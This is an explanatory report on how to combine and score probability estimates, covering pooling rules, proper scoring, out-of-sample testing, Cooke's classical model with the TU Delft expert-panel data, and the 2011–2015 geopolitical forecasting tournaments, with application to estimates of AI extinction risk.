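# Building track records to validate methods for aggregating AI risk judgments

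## What it means to test a way of combining risk estimates

Forecast aggregation combines several probability estimates for one event into a single estimate. The formula used is called an aggregation method, or pooling rule. Weather forecasters use such rules to combine the output of several models, and safety engineers use them to combine the judgments of expert panels. People who estimate the risk from advanced AI face the same task, but their estimates often differ by a factor of ten or more, and nobody can yet check them.

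The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022, is a well-known case. In a summary written with the Institute, Hadshar reports that the median superforecaster put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 at 0.38%, while the median AI expert put it at 3%. Superforecasters are people selected for top accuracy in earlier tournaments, mostly on short-run geopolitical questions. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that four months of discussion, with incentives to share the best arguments, did not materially move either group.

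Getting one number from these people therefore requires a rule for combining their estimates. The two medians already come from a rule, which the Institute chose over the alternatives. Even pooling everyone and taking the median again would be a substantive decision, because the 88 superforecasters who answered the question would outnumber the 29 experts and dominate the result.

### The main pooling rules

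Suppose five forecasters put the probability of some catastrophe at 0.5%, 1%, 3%, 10% and 40%.

The mean, or linear pool, is (p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ)/n. Here it is 10.9%, and the 40% forecast accounts for almost three quarters of that. The median is the middle value, here 3%.

The geometric mean of odds combines odds instead of probabilities. The odds of an event are p/(1 − p), so 10% becomes 1 to 9, or 0.111. The method multiplies the n odds together, takes the nth root to get pooled odds o, and converts back to a probability with p = o/(1 + o). Averaging the log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), and converting back gives the same answer. For the five forecasters, the average log-odds is −3.19, which corresponds to 3.9%. Statisticians also call this method logarithmic pooling. Neyman's thesis, *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024), describes the arithmetic mean of probabilities as the simplest and most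 widely used method and suggests that people have somewhat overlooked logarithmic pooling.

Extremising moves a pooled probability further from 50%, usually by multiplying its log-odds by a number above 1. It can help when forecasters hold different pieces of evidence, since each forecaster stays closer to 50% than all the evidence together would warrant. *Combining multiple probability predictions using a simple logit model* (Satopää, Baron and colleagues, 2014) derives such a rule, with one adjustable parameter, from a model of how experts estimate probabilities. A factor of 2.5 looks like a moderate correction on ordinary questions, where it would move a pooled estimate of 70% to 89%. The same factor changes the average log-odds of −3.19 to −7.98, which lowers the pooled estimate from 3.9% to 0.034%, a reduction of more than a hundredfold.

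The rules also differ in which forecaster they respond to. In the table, one forecaster at a time has a change of mind.

| Rule | Original five estimates | Lowest estimate falls from 0.5% to 0.005% | Highest estimate rises from 40% to 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 10.9% | 10.8% | 18.9% |
| Median | 3% | 3% | 3% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 3.9% | 1.6% | 5.5% |
| Same, extremised by 2.5 | 0.034% | 0.0034% | 0.083% |

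The mean barely registers a hundredfold drop at the bottom, and the median registers neither change.

Each of these rules can take weights. A weighted linear pool is w₁p₁ + … + wₙpₙ, where the weights sum to 1. Equal weighting gives every estimate a weight of 1/n, while performance weighting bases the weights on forecasters' measured accuracy on earlier or test questions. If the forecaster at 1% has the best record and gets a weight of 0.6, with 0.1 for each of the others, the linear pool gives 6.0%. If the forecaster at 40% gets the 0.6 instead, the pool gives 25%.

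People have tried to settle the choice by argument. If one expert says 1% and another says 10%, the geometric mean of odds gives 3.2% and the mean of the probabilities gives 5.5%. The essay *Average probabilities, not log odds* uses this case, with a listener who has no idea which expert to trust, to argue for the mean. The mean is correct if exactly one expert has the right probability and each is equally likely to be that one. But its result depends on whether the estimates are averaged before or after updating on new evidence. If new evidence multiplies everyone's odds by ten, averaging first gives 37%, while updating first gives 31%. The geometric mean of odds gives the same answer in either order, because multiplying each expert's odds by ten also multiplies their geometric mean by ten. Which property matters more depends on why the experts disagree, and since that is usually unknown,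 there is reason to look at how the rules have performed.

### Scoring a forecast

To measure performance, an analyst needs a score and a resolved question, which is one whose outcome has been recorded under rules fixed beforehand. The Brier score for one question is (p − y)², where p is the forecast probability and y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. The analyst averages this score over many questions, and lower is better. In the example, the mean of 10.9% scores 0.109² = 0.012 if the catastrophe does not happen and 0.891² = 0.79 if it does.

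The log score is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened, so lower is again better. The mean, 10.9%, scores −ln(0.891) = 0.12 if the event does not happen and −ln(0.109) = 2.2 if it does. The extremised estimate of 0.034% scores almost zero in the first case and 8.0 in the second. A forecaster who gives 0% to an event that happens gets an infinite log score, whereas the Brier score cannot exceed 1.

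Both scores are proper, which means that forecasters get the best expected score by reporting what they believe. Under the Brier score, a forecaster who believes q and reports p expects a penalty of (p − q)² + q(1 − q), which is smallest when p = q. The absolute difference between p and y is not a proper score, because a forecaster who believed 3% would do best to report zero.

Propriety guarantees that the true probability wins in the long run, but it doesn't determine how to rank forecasts that are all wrong. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025) point out in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* that different proper scores can rank imperfect forecasters differently even with unlimited data. This matters a good deal for rare events. Suppose the true probability is 1% on every question in a long series. One aggregation method always answers 3.9%, about four times too high,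 and another always answers 0.034%, about thirty times too low. Their average Brier scores are 0.0108 and 0.0100, so the second method wins. Their average log scores are 0.072 and 0.080, so the first method wins. The Brier score measures error in absolute percentage points, so a thirtyfold underestimate of a 1% risk counts as a small mistake, which an analyst concerned about catastrophes may not want.

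Scores and pooling rules are also connected. *From Proper Scoring Rules to Max-Min Optimal Forecast Aggregation* (Neyman and Roughgarden, 2021) considers a forecaster who earns money according to some score and hires experts, paying them by the same score in proportion to their weights. To get the best worst-case profit, the forecaster should use the mean if payment follows the Brier score, and the geometric mean of odds if it follows the log score. In the five-person example, with equal weights, the mean's Brier score is better than the average of the five individual Brier scores by 0.022, the variance of the five estimates, whether or not the event happens. Under the log score, the geometric mean of odds is better than the individual average by 0.092, again whether or not the event happens.

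A crowd beating its average member is weak evidence for a pooling rule. Under the Brier score, the mean forecast is mathematically guaranteed to score better than the members do on average whenever they disagree. A useful test compares different pooling rules on the same questions.

Calibration is a separate property, the agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. Events that a well-calibrated forecaster puts at 10% happen about one time in ten. A forecaster can be well calibrated without separating likelier events from less likely ones. If 100 of 1,000 questions resolve yes, a forecaster who says 10% every time is perfectly calibrated and scores 0.090. Another forecaster says 50% on 100 of the questions and 5.6% on the other 900, and 50 events happen in each group. This forecaster is just as well calibrated but scores 0.072, because the forecasts separate likelier events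 from less likely ones. Waghmare and Ziegel describe how, in general, a proper score splits into miscalibration, discrimination and the uncertainty of the questions themselves.

For questions with a numerical answer, such as a benchmark score, the usual counterpart of the Brier score is the continuous ranked probability score. It computes the Brier score for the question "will the value be at most x?" at every x and adds up the results.

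### Testing on questions the rule has not seen

A rule with adjustable parts, such as weights or an extremising factor, can look good simply because somebody adjusted those parts to fit the answers.

Suppose ten forecasters have exactly the same skill. On each yes-or-no question, each independently has a 70% chance of favouring the correct side, and gives the side they favour a probability of 70%. After five questions, there is an 84% chance that at least one of them has been right every time. That forecaster's Brier score is 0.09, while the equal-weight mean of all ten forecasts scores about 0.18, so an analyst choosing weights from these data would put all the weight on that forecaster. On new questions, the same forecaster is wrong 30% of the time, like everyone else, and has an expected score of 0.21, while the mean still scores about 0.18. The ranking was therefore wrong in-sample, on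 the questions used to set the weights, and only an out-of-sample test could reveal the error.

Performance weighting can still work on new questions if forecasters differ in skill and the record is long enough to show it. Whether it does has to be tested, and the answer can change with the number of questions and forecasters.

Deriving a rule from theory gives the analyst fewer chances to fit noise. *Combining Probability Forecasts and Understanding Probability Extremizing through Information Diversity* (2015) contrasts an empirical approach, which tries various rules on a training set and keeps the one that performs best, with a theoretical approach, which starts from a probability model and works out the best rule under its assumptions. The theoretical result depends on those assumptions, so a derived rule needs testing on new questions too.

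New questions are scarce, so the standard approach is to reuse existing ones through cross-validation. The analyst splits the data into, for example, five blocks, fits the rule on four, scores it on the fifth, and repeats until every block has been used as the test. *A survey of cross-validation procedures for model selection* (2009) traces the concern behind this method to Larson, who noticed in the early 1930s that training and evaluating on the same data gives an overoptimistic result. Basic cross-validation assumes that the held-out data are independent of the training data and come from the same distribution. Neither assumption may hold well in forecasting archives. Ten questions about one AI model's release may all depend on the same unexpected event, and if six of them are in the training blocks, the other four provide little independent evidence. It helps to keep related questions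 in the same block, and to fit on earlier years and test on later ones, which is closer to how people would use the rule.

If an analyst cross-validates forty rules and reports the best score, some of the winning rule's lead over the others is luck. *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset Poorly Predict Hundreds* (2026), which had many prediction methods to choose from, calls this the winner's curse and addresses it with nested cross-validation. To do the same for pooling rules with 100 resolved questions, an analyst would set aside 20, use cross-validation within the other 80 to choose a rule and its settings, score that choice on the 20, and repeat with a different 20 until every question has been set aside once. The final score then measures the whole procedure, including the choice of rule and settings.

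### Why AI risk is a hard case

All of this requires outcomes to check the estimates against. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which draws on a workshop of 22 experts, explains why there are none for the largest AI risks. An actuary can check a flood model against flood records, but the catastrophes that AI risk models describe have not occurred, and near-misses that might stand in for them are poorly documented. Waiting for the catastrophes would defeat the purpose of the models, which is to help people avoid them.

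Jackson and colleagues write about risk models, which break a scenario into steps and put a probability on each, but their argument applies equally to pooled opinions. Many of the probabilities in those models come from experts, and Jackson and colleagues list combining expert judgments with other evidence as an open problem. In the RAND report *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) find that forecasting when AI will match people at most economically valuable work also "lacks resolved forecasts for calibration". They add that people with similar training, in the same organisations and looking at the same data, often reach very different conclusions about risk.

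We would also learn little by waiting until 2100. Suppose AI has not caused human extinction by then. The forecaster who put the risk at 0.38% gave that outcome a 99.62% chance, and the forecaster who put it at 3% gave it a 97% chance. The ratio of these probabilities is 1.03, which is almost no evidence for one forecaster over the other. Even 100 independent risks of this size might not separate them. The chance of seeing no event at all would be 5% if each risk were 3%, and 68% if each were 0.38%.

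Jackson and colleagues suggest some partial substitutes. One is to check how much a risk model's output changes when its inputs change. Another is to test single components, for example by comparing an estimate of how much AI helps a novice hacker with the results of a randomised trial in which novices attempt a task with an AI model's help. Such a trial yields a real outcome, though only for one link in the chain. Because sensitivity checks don't compare the risk model with any real outcome, a model whose output is stable can still be wrong.

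They also favour running several models side by side and treat agreement between them as grounds for more confidence, but this is justified only to the extent that the models err independently. Models that share a source or an assumption can agree because they share an error, which averaging cannot remove. The workshop paper cites weather forecasting, where analysts weight models by their predictive skill, but forecasters measure that skill against a steady supply of observed weather.

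Some decisions require an accurate absolute figure, while for others a ranking may be enough. Jackson and colleagues note that two models may give widely different estimates of expected damage and still rank the available interventions in the same order, which may be enough for setting priorities. But a regulator who must act once a risk passes a fixed threshold needs the absolute figure. With a threshold of 1%, for example, the five forecasters' mean, median and geometric mean of odds are all high enough to require action, but the extremised figure is not.

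Analysts can still test pooling rules indirectly, by comparing them on questions that do resolve, including smaller questions about AI, and then arguing about how far the results carry over to questions that do not. The strength of that argument depends on how closely the two sets of questions match, above all in how rare the events are, how far ahead the forecasts look and how much error the forecasters share. Analysts first need to establish which combining and weighting rules have kept their advantage on questions that nobody used to fit them. They then need to establish what records of AI forecasts, evaluation results and incident predictions people would have to keep for anyone to run the same comparison on AI risk.

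## The Delft database of expert panels and weighting by past accuracy

Roger Cooke, a mathematician at Delft University of Technology, developed the best-known method for weighting experts by their measured accuracy. He called it the classical model, by analogy with classical hypothesis testing. Analysts have used it with panels on nuclear accidents, volcanic eruptions, melting ice sheets and food-borne disease. They ask each expert questions of interest, which nobody can answer yet, and calibration questions from the same field, whose answers the analysts already know or will soon learn.

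In 2008 Cooke and Louis Goossens published the data from the first 45 professional studies as the TU Delft database, and Cooke has since added later studies. The database includes both the experts' answers and the true values, so researchers can use it to check whether weights based on past accuracy beat equal weights on new questions.

### How the classical model sets weights

The experts estimate quantities, such as how many meat samples will test positive for salmonella. For each quantity, an expert gives three numbers: a low value that the truth has a 5% chance of falling below, a median, and a high value that it has a 95% chance of falling below. These numbers mark off four intervals. If the expert's probabilities are right, the intervals should contain 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the true values.

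The analyst then calculates the share of true values that fell in each interval. With s for the observed shares and p for the expected ones, the mismatch is I(s,p) = Σ sᵢ ln(sᵢ/pᵢ), which is zero when they agree. If the expert's probabilities are right and the N questions are independent, 2N·I(s,p) roughly follows a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom. The expert's statistical accuracy is the p-value from this distribution, meaning the chance of a mismatch at least as large as the observed one, so higher is better.

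Hanea and Nane (2021), in *An In-Depth Perspective on the Classical Model*, describe an expert who answers ten questions. Three true values fall below the expert's 5% point, two fall in each middle interval, and three fall above the 95% point. The expert's 5% to 95% ranges therefore contain only four of the ten true values, when they should contain about nine. The two tails contribute 2 × 0.3 × ln(0.3/0.05) = 1.075 to the mismatch and the two middle intervals contribute 2 × 0.2 × ln(0.2/0.45) = −0.324, so the total is 0.751. Multiplying by 2N = 20 gives 15.0, and the p-value is about 0.002. The best possible result on ten questions, with counts of 1, 4, 4 and 1, gives a p-value of 0.83.

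An expert could do well on this measure by giving very wide ranges, so the model also has an information score. For each question, the analyst sets a background range that covers all the experts' answers and the true value, usually with 10% added at each end. The score is Σ fᵢ ln(fᵢ/rᵢ), where the fᵢ are again 5%, 45%, 45% and 5%, and rᵢ is the fraction of the background range that interval i covers. On a scale from 0 to 100, an expert who answers 30, 50 and 70 scores 0.55, while one who answers 5, 15 and 25 scores 1.22. The true value affects this score only slightly, by helping to set the background range.

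An expert's weight is proportional to statistical accuracy times information, and is zero if accuracy falls below a cut-off. If the overconfident expert above has an information score of 1.22, and a colleague with the best possible accuracy has an information score of 0.55, the products are 0.0022 and 0.46. Even without a cut-off, the overconfident expert would get only about 0.5% of the weight.

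The analyst sets the cut-off by trying each possible level and keeping the one whose weighted combination scores best on the calibration questions. The combination is a linear pool of whole probability distributions instead of single probabilities.

The accuracy score can penalise good forecasts. *Weighting and aggregating expert ecological judgments* (Hemming, Hanea and colleagues, 2020) describes an expert whose median is exactly right on nine questions out of ten. A true value equal to the median counts as falling in the interval below it, so the counts for the four intervals might be 1, 9, 0 and 0, which gives a p-value of 0.003. Hanea and Nane also warn against reading much into differences between reasonably good scores. In their example, two experts score 0.83 and 0.39 although their answers differ only in four medians, and the lower scorer's four are exactly right. The weighting formula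 still treats the higher scorer as about twice as accurate.

### Performance weights against equal weights

Performance weighting scored higher than equal weighting in 44 of the original 45 studies. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) gives two reasons to discount this result. The comparison scored each method by accuracy times information, the same product that sets the weights, and it used the same questions that had set them.

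Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, examined 33 professional panels run between 2006 and March 2015, each with 4 to 21 experts and 7 to 17 calibration questions. When the same questions were used to set the weights and score the methods, performance weighting beat equal weighting in all but one panel, and its combined score averaged 3.36 times as high (geometric mean). To avoid this reuse of questions, they then split each panel's calibration questions into a training set and a test set in every possible way, set the weights on the training questions, and scored both methods on the test questions.

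| Share of questions used for training | Panels where performance weighting won (of 33) | Chance of at least that many wins if the methods were equal | Average score ratio, performance to equal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 22 | 4% | 1.22 |
| 20% | 19 | 24% | 1.25 |
| 50% | 22 | 4% | 1.28 |
| 70% | 26 | 0.07% | 1.38 |
| 80% | 26 | 0.07% | 1.44 |
| 90% | 25 | 0.2% | 1.53 |

Colson and Cooke prefer the 80% split, because weights based on only a few questions vary widely and differ greatly from the weights the full study would use. At that split the advantage falls from an in-sample ratio of 3.36 to 1.44, so more than half of the in-sample ratio came from fitting. One panel, on flight-crew error, has a ratio of 7.5, and without it the average would be about 1.37.

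At the 80% split, the performance-weighted combination scores only about 75% as high as the equal-weight one on statistical accuracy, but about twice as high on information, the other part of the score. Its ranges are therefore much narrower but somewhat less well calibrated. Whether that is a good trade depends on the use, and a regulator worried about surprises in the tail might refuse it.

*Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) extended the test to 49 panels with 530 experts and 580 calibration questions. Performance weighting did better than equal weighting in 42 of the panels, and the average ratio was 1.63. The out-of-sample accuracy score averaged 0.43 for performance weighting and 0.54 for equal weighting. Cooke and colleagues consider this loss of accuracy small compared with the gain in information, since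 doubling the information score roughly halves the width of the 90% ranges.

However, the test measures accuracy poorly. At the 80% split, a panel with ten calibration questions has only two left for testing, and the accuracy score on two questions can take just five values. A perfectly calibrated expert would average about 0.56 on such a test, so equal weighting comes close to perfect calibration and performance weighting falls short of it.

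The size of the gain depends mostly on whether the panel contains a good expert. In the 33 panels, the ratio averaged 1.54 where the best expert's accuracy score was above 0.05 and 1.14 where it was below. The number of experts and the number of calibration questions made no detectable difference. In 12 of the 33 panels, weights based on the full set of calibration questions went entirely to one expert, so the combined judgment was that one person's opinion.

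### Combining distributions or combining medians

Many surveys ask only for a best guess and average the answers. To see how much accuracy this loses, Cooke and colleagues used 570 questions from the database to compare the plain average of the experts' medians with the median of the experts' combined distribution.

The typical error of the averaged medians was 1.46 times the error from combining the distributions with equal weights, and 1.65 times the error from combining them with performance weights. Cooke and colleagues describe these as improvements of 46% and 65%, though the error fell by about 32% and 39%. Most of the reduction came from asking experts for ranges and combining their whole distributions. Performance weighting added less, and its weights were fitted to the same questions used to measure the error.

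For one question, 48 experts estimated how many of 11,277 samples of raw ground beef had tested positive for salmonella. The answer was 200. A few very high guesses pulled the average of the experts' medians up to 533, while the medians of both combined distributions were close to 200.

Averaging the end points of experts' ranges is more likely to produce an overconfident range than pooling their distributions. If one expert's 90% range runs from 0 to 1 and another's runs from 10 to 11, averaging the end points gives a range from 5 to 6, which both experts consider very unlikely. Pooling the distributions spreads the probability between 0 and 11. Colson and Cooke studied 33 panels, and in 18 of them the averaged ranges failed a statistical test of calibration at the 5% level. Hemming and colleagues also found that averaging end points gave overconfident ranges in a separate set of forecasts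 about the Great Barrier Reef.

### Testing whether experts really differ

Weighting experts by past accuracy makes sense only if their scores reflect lasting differences between them. About three quarters of the 530 experts had accuracy scores below 0.05, and in the 33 earlier panels the best expert's score was typically hundreds of thousands of times the worst expert's. But luck can also produce large gaps in such a sensitive score when each expert answers ten questions.

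Cooke and colleagues tested what they call the random expert hypothesis, that all the differences between experts are noise, by shuffling the answers within each panel. In a panel of 15 experts and 10 questions, a made-up "expert 1" receives one randomly chosen real answer to each question, "expert 2" receives another from those left over, and so on until all the answers are used. If real experts differed only by luck, their panels would look like the shuffled ones.

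Cooke and colleagues shuffled each of the 49 panels 1,000 times. The real panel's average accuracy score was higher than the median shuffled panel's in 42 of the 49 cases, and it was in the top 5% in 20, where chance would give two or three. The spread between experts was also larger than shuffling could produce. If luck alone were at work, a combined test on average accuracy would give a result this extreme about 3.5 times in a trillion. They estimate that the luck-only hypothesis may still hold in about a fifth of the panels.

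Shuffling reproduced the very low scores less well than the very high ones. This is stronger evidence that some experts are consistently poor than that some are consistently excellent, so the case for removing weak experts is clearer than the case for giving all the weight to the top scorer. *Uncertainty-Aware Trust Estimation for Multi-LLM Systems* reports a similar result for combinations of language models.

 

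*Uncertainty-Aware Trust Estimation for Multi-LLM Systems via Structured Expert Judgement* (2026) found that equal averaging performed well when all the models were strong, and that Cooke's weights gave the clearest gain when some of the models were unreliable.

Cooke and colleagues also argue that equal weighting could be at least as good as performance weighting only if the random expert hypothesis were true, so rejecting the hypothesis also rejects equal weighting. This goes too far, because even when experts differ in skill, ten questions may measure the differences too poorly for the weights to help, or the weaker experts' errors may still cancel some of the stronger experts' errors. The shuffling test shows that experts differ in skill, but only a comparison on unseen questions can show that performance weighting uses those differences well enough to beat equal weighting.

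### The dispute over how to run the comparison

Robert Clemen raised the question of out-of-sample performance in 2008. According to Colson and Cooke, he removed one calibration question at a time, recalculated the weights, and predicted the missing answer. Performance weighting won in 9 of the 14 studies he chose. A result at least that good would occur by chance about one time in five.

Cooke (2013), in *Validating Expert Judgment with the Classical Model*, replies that this procedure is biased against performance weighting, because removing a question raises the weight of the experts who answered it badly. In his example, two experts predict coin flips, and one gives heads an 80% chance while the other gives it 20%. After equal numbers of heads and tails, they have equal weight and their combined forecast for heads is 50%. If the analyst removes one tail, the first expert gets four times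 the weight of the second, and the combined forecast rises to 68%, leaving only 32% for the tail it has to predict. Over ten flips, this reduces the probability assigned to the whole sequence to about 1% of what equal weights would give.

The bias is real, but it is this large only because removing a single question changes the weights so much, which is itself a drawback. In a study of how radioactive material disperses in the air, one expert's weight ranged from 0.41 to 1 depending on which of 23 questions Cooke removed. The newer data also weaken Clemen's concern. With ten questions, a 90% training set leaves out one question at a time, much as Clemen did, and performance weighting still did better in 25 of Colson and Cooke's 33 panels.

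Shi-Woei Lin and Chih-Hsing Cheng applied the same leave-one-out approach to more of the database. In 2008, they found a significant advantage for performance weighting across 28 studies, though it was smaller than the in-sample advantage. In 2009, with 40 studies, they found no significant difference. *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (Williams, Wilson and Wilson, 2020) cites the 2009 paper among its evidence that equal weights do about as well as the alternatives or only slightly worse.

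Cooke's reply addresses both the bias and the computer code. Cooke (2016), in *Supplementary Online Material for Cross Validation of Classical Model*, compares Lin and Cheng's 2008 in-sample scores with the published ones and finds large differences. For a panel on space debris, Lin and Cheng's performance-weighted score was 0.000006, while the published score was 0.25. In six of the 28 studies, Cooke could not tell which panel they had used. He concedes that some of the published figures came from old software with poor resolution, which might explain part of one discrepancy. These mismatches are a good reason to distrust the null result, but we can't infer from them what a correct version of the 2009 analysis would have found.

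Cooke also faulted the code of Franco Flandoli and colleagues, who had tested five datasets in 2011 and generally found performance weighting more accurate.

In one of them, on the volcano Vesuvius, performance weighting came out slightly ahead with their code, at 0.377 to 0.365, but well behind with the checked code, at 0.231 to 0.380.

Researchers have also argued about how to score the methods. Clemen proposed judging each method by how close its median came to the truth, and in 2012 Lin and Ssu-Wei Huang used the Brier score.

 

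Cooke answers that the classical model does not aim for a good median, and he objects to scoring each question separately and adding up the scores. In his example, two forecasters each give probabilities of rain for 1,000 days. The first is perfectly calibrated and has a Brier score of 0.168. The second is badly calibrated, because it always rains when the forecast is above 50% and never rains when it is below, but gets a better Brier score of 0.083.

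Cooke considers this a fault in the Brier score. Many users would prefer the second forecaster, who is always on the right side of 50% and whose probabilities an analyst could easily correct. The disagreement is about what to reward, and data cannot settle it. Performance weighting still does fairly well by Clemen's measure. Colson and Cooke report that its median was closer to the truth in 74% of the out-of-sample predictions in an analysis by Justin Eggstaff, Thomas Mazzuchi and Shahram Sarkani.

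That analysis, published in 2014, was also the first to use every possible split of the calibration questions. It covered 62 studies, and performance weighting had the better combined score in 45. The studies were not all independent, because Eggstaff and colleagues had divided some large panels into several parts with the same experts. Colson and Cooke dropped the divided panels and those already in their own set, which left 31 wins in 40. Their own set added 23 wins in 33, averaged over all training sizes, for a total of 54 wins in 73 panels. Colson and Cooke also corrected small errors in Eggstaff's code for their own panels, but did not recalculate the older results.

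The best size for the training set is unsettled, and Cooke's own advice has changed. In 2008 he split the questions from 13 large panels in half and used each half to predict the other. Performance weighting did better in 20 of the 26 comparisons. By 2013 he had identified a problem with using halves. For a given overall score, an expert who does unusually well on one half will tend to do worse on the other. He then recommended training on fewer than half the questions and keeping at least eight for the test. For a panel with ten questions, that means training on one or two. Performance weighting did better in 22 of the 33 later panels with one training question and in 19 with two. Four years later, he and Colson recommended training on 80% of the questions, which gave better results for performance weighting in 26 of the 33.

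Ten questions are too few both to set stable weights and to test them, so each recommendation fixes one problem and creates another. A test this short can also rank experts wrongly. By Cooke's calculations, an expert whose 90% ranges contain the true value only 60% of the time has a 24% chance of outscoring a perfectly calibrated expert on five questions, and a 14% chance on ten. Performance weighting does better on average at every training size, but the strength of the evidence depends on how the questions are split between training and testing.

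### Newer analyses and the limits of the data

Hemming and colleagues tested the classical model on forecasts that its developers had not collected. In these forecasts, 58 participants in eight groups had answered 13 questions about future conditions on the Great Barrier Reef. The typical group's accuracy score was 0.36 under equal weighting and under most versions of performance weighting, but the versions with a cut-off had clearly higher information scores. The comparison was in sample only, and Hemming and colleagues stress that improvement is not guaranteed in any given case.

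Other recent work re-examines the accuracy score. The chi-squared approximation is poor with ten questions. *Scoring rules and performance, new analysis of expert judgment data* (Nane and Cooke, 2024) proposes a version of the continuous ranked probability score that allows an exact test, and applies it to 6,761 expert forecasts. *Continuous Distributions and Measures of Statistical Accuracy for Structured Expert Judgment* (Rongen, Nane and colleagues, 2025) compares five accuracy measures on 6,864 estimates from 49 studies and finds that they behave differently. *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model* (2026) proposes a correction for calibration questions that depend on one another. When questions share a cause, the usual p-value can make an expert look much better or worse than the evidence warrants.

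Hanea and Nane recommend at least 15 calibration questions where time allows, up from the eight to ten in the original guidance. They advise weighting experts equally when all of them score very badly, since the formula could otherwise give all the weight to the one who scored least badly.

For each panel, the database holds each expert's percentiles and the true answers to the calibration questions. It rarely holds answers to the questions of interest, because in most studies nobody has been able to observe them in time. Even the out-of-sample tests therefore show only that accuracy carries over from some calibration questions to others. Older studies did not always publish their questions, and Hanea and Nane recommend that future ones also report whether each question was about the future or the past, and whether it came from the panel's own field or a neighbouring one. Without that information,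 it is hard to study how far skill carries over as questions become less alike.

Nearly all the answers are also ranges for quantities, whereas estimates of AI risk are mostly probabilities of events. Cooke proposed a version of the model for event probabilities in 1991, but Hanea and Nane report that analysts have seldom used it and that it needs many more calibration questions. The Delft results are therefore more relevant to forecasts of quantities related to AI, such as test scores or spending, than to estimates of the probability of a catastrophe.

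## Geopolitical forecasting tournaments, 2011 to 2015

The record for probabilities of events is much larger than the one from the Delft panels. From 2011 to 2015 the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for the US intelligence agencies, ran four seasons of forecasting tournaments. Five university-based teams recruited forecasters, collected their probabilities and competed to produce the most accurate combined forecasts. The Good Judgment Project, led by the psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers, won every year.

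Its forecasters answered questions about geopolitics, economics and public health, such as whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office before 1 January 2012. The four seasons had 85, 114, 147 and 136 resolved questions, or 482 in all, and the median question stayed open for 82 days. The first season began with 2,246 participants (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014, *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament*). They all had at least a bachelor's degree and chose which questions to answer. The project paid active participants a fixed sum regardless of accuracy and published the best scores on leaderboards.

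IARPA scored forecasts with the original form of the Brier score, which adds up the squared errors for every possible answer. On a yes-or-no question this is twice the version described earlier, so it runs from 0 to 2. A forecast of 90% scores 0.02 if the event happens and 1.62 if it doesn't, and a forecast of 50% always scores 0.50. All Brier scores in this section use this scale.

The project scored each person's standing forecast on every day a question was open, then averaged the scores over days and over questions. For the days before someone's first forecast, it filled in the average score of the other forecasters in the same group. Without this correction, people could have looked skilled just by waiting until the answer was nearly obvious.

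### The winning rule

Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues (2024), in *Crowd Prediction Systems*, describe the rule that the project used in the fourth season. It has four steps:

1. Keep only recent forecasts. For ordinary teams, the rule used roughly the latest 20% of forecasts on each question.
2. Give each remaining forecaster a weight. Past accuracy counted most, and the most accurate forecaster got about 16 times the weight of the median one. People who updated often, spent more time on the website or did better on tests of intelligence and political knowledge also got more weight.
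3. Take the weighted average, p.
4. Extremise it with the formula pᵃ/(pᵃ + (1 − p)ᵃ), where a was 1.5 for ordinary teams.

Suppose five people forecast an event at 40%, 50%, 60%, 70% and 80%, and the first two forecasts are weeks old. The simple average is 60%. Dropping the old forecasts raises it to 70%. If the other three forecasters have weights of 1, 2 and 5, the weighted average is 75%, or odds of 3 to 1. Extremising raises the odds to 3^1.5, or about 5.2 to 1, so the final forecast is 84%.

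The last step multiplies the log-odds of the average by a. Satopää and colleagues do the averaging in log-odds as well. Their formula is

ln(p̂/(1 − p̂)) = a × (1/n) × Σ ln(pᵢ/(1 − pᵢ)),

where p̂ is the combined forecast. They tested it on forecasts of 69 geopolitical events by more than 1,300 people, and it beat several widely used rules. *Aggregating Forecasts*, a set of course slides, works through an example with forecasts of 40%, 50%, 60%, 75% and 75%. The odds multiply to 9, so their geometric mean is 9^(1/5) = 1.55, or 61%. With a = 2.5 the combined odds are 9^(1/2) = 3, or 75%.

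### Why an average can be too timid

One way to derive a formula of this kind is to assume that each forecaster's log-odds equal the correct log-odds multiplied by some fraction λ, plus random error. Averaging the log-odds removes most of the error but leaves the fraction, so the analyst divides the average by λ. The essay *Extremizing with the logistic model* sets out this argument but also objects that there is no obvious reason for the bias to be multiplicative. A constant added to everyone's log-odds would require a different correction.

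*Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme* (Baron et al., 2014) gives a two-part explanation. The first part is that probabilities can't go below 0 or above 1, which limits how far a forecast near either end can err in that direction. Suppose the evidence supports odds of 9 to 1, or 90%. One forecaster reports those odds, another reports odds five times higher, and a third reports odds five times lower. Their probabilities are 90%, 98% and 64%, which average 84%. The two errors are the same size in odds, but the high forecast is only 8 percentage points above 90% while the low one is 26 points below it. The median and the geometric mean of odds both still give 90%, so this problem mainly affects the mean of the probabilities.

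The second reason, that forecasters who hold only part of the evidence stay closer to 50%, applies to all three rules. If five people start from even odds, and each finds a different, independent piece of evidence that doubles the odds of the event, each will report 2 to 1, or 67%. Any average of their forecasts is then also 67%, but someone who had seen all five pieces would report 2⁵ = 32 to 1, or 97%. Multiplying the average log-odds by 5 gives the same answer.

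Now suppose the five people had all read the same report. They have only one piece of evidence between them, so 67% is the right forecast, but a factor of 5 still produces 97%. The extremised forecast has an expected Brier score of 0.63, which is worse than the plain average's 0.44 and even the 0.50 from always saying 50%. The correct factor therefore depends on how much of the evidence forecasters share, which can't be determined from their probabilities alone.

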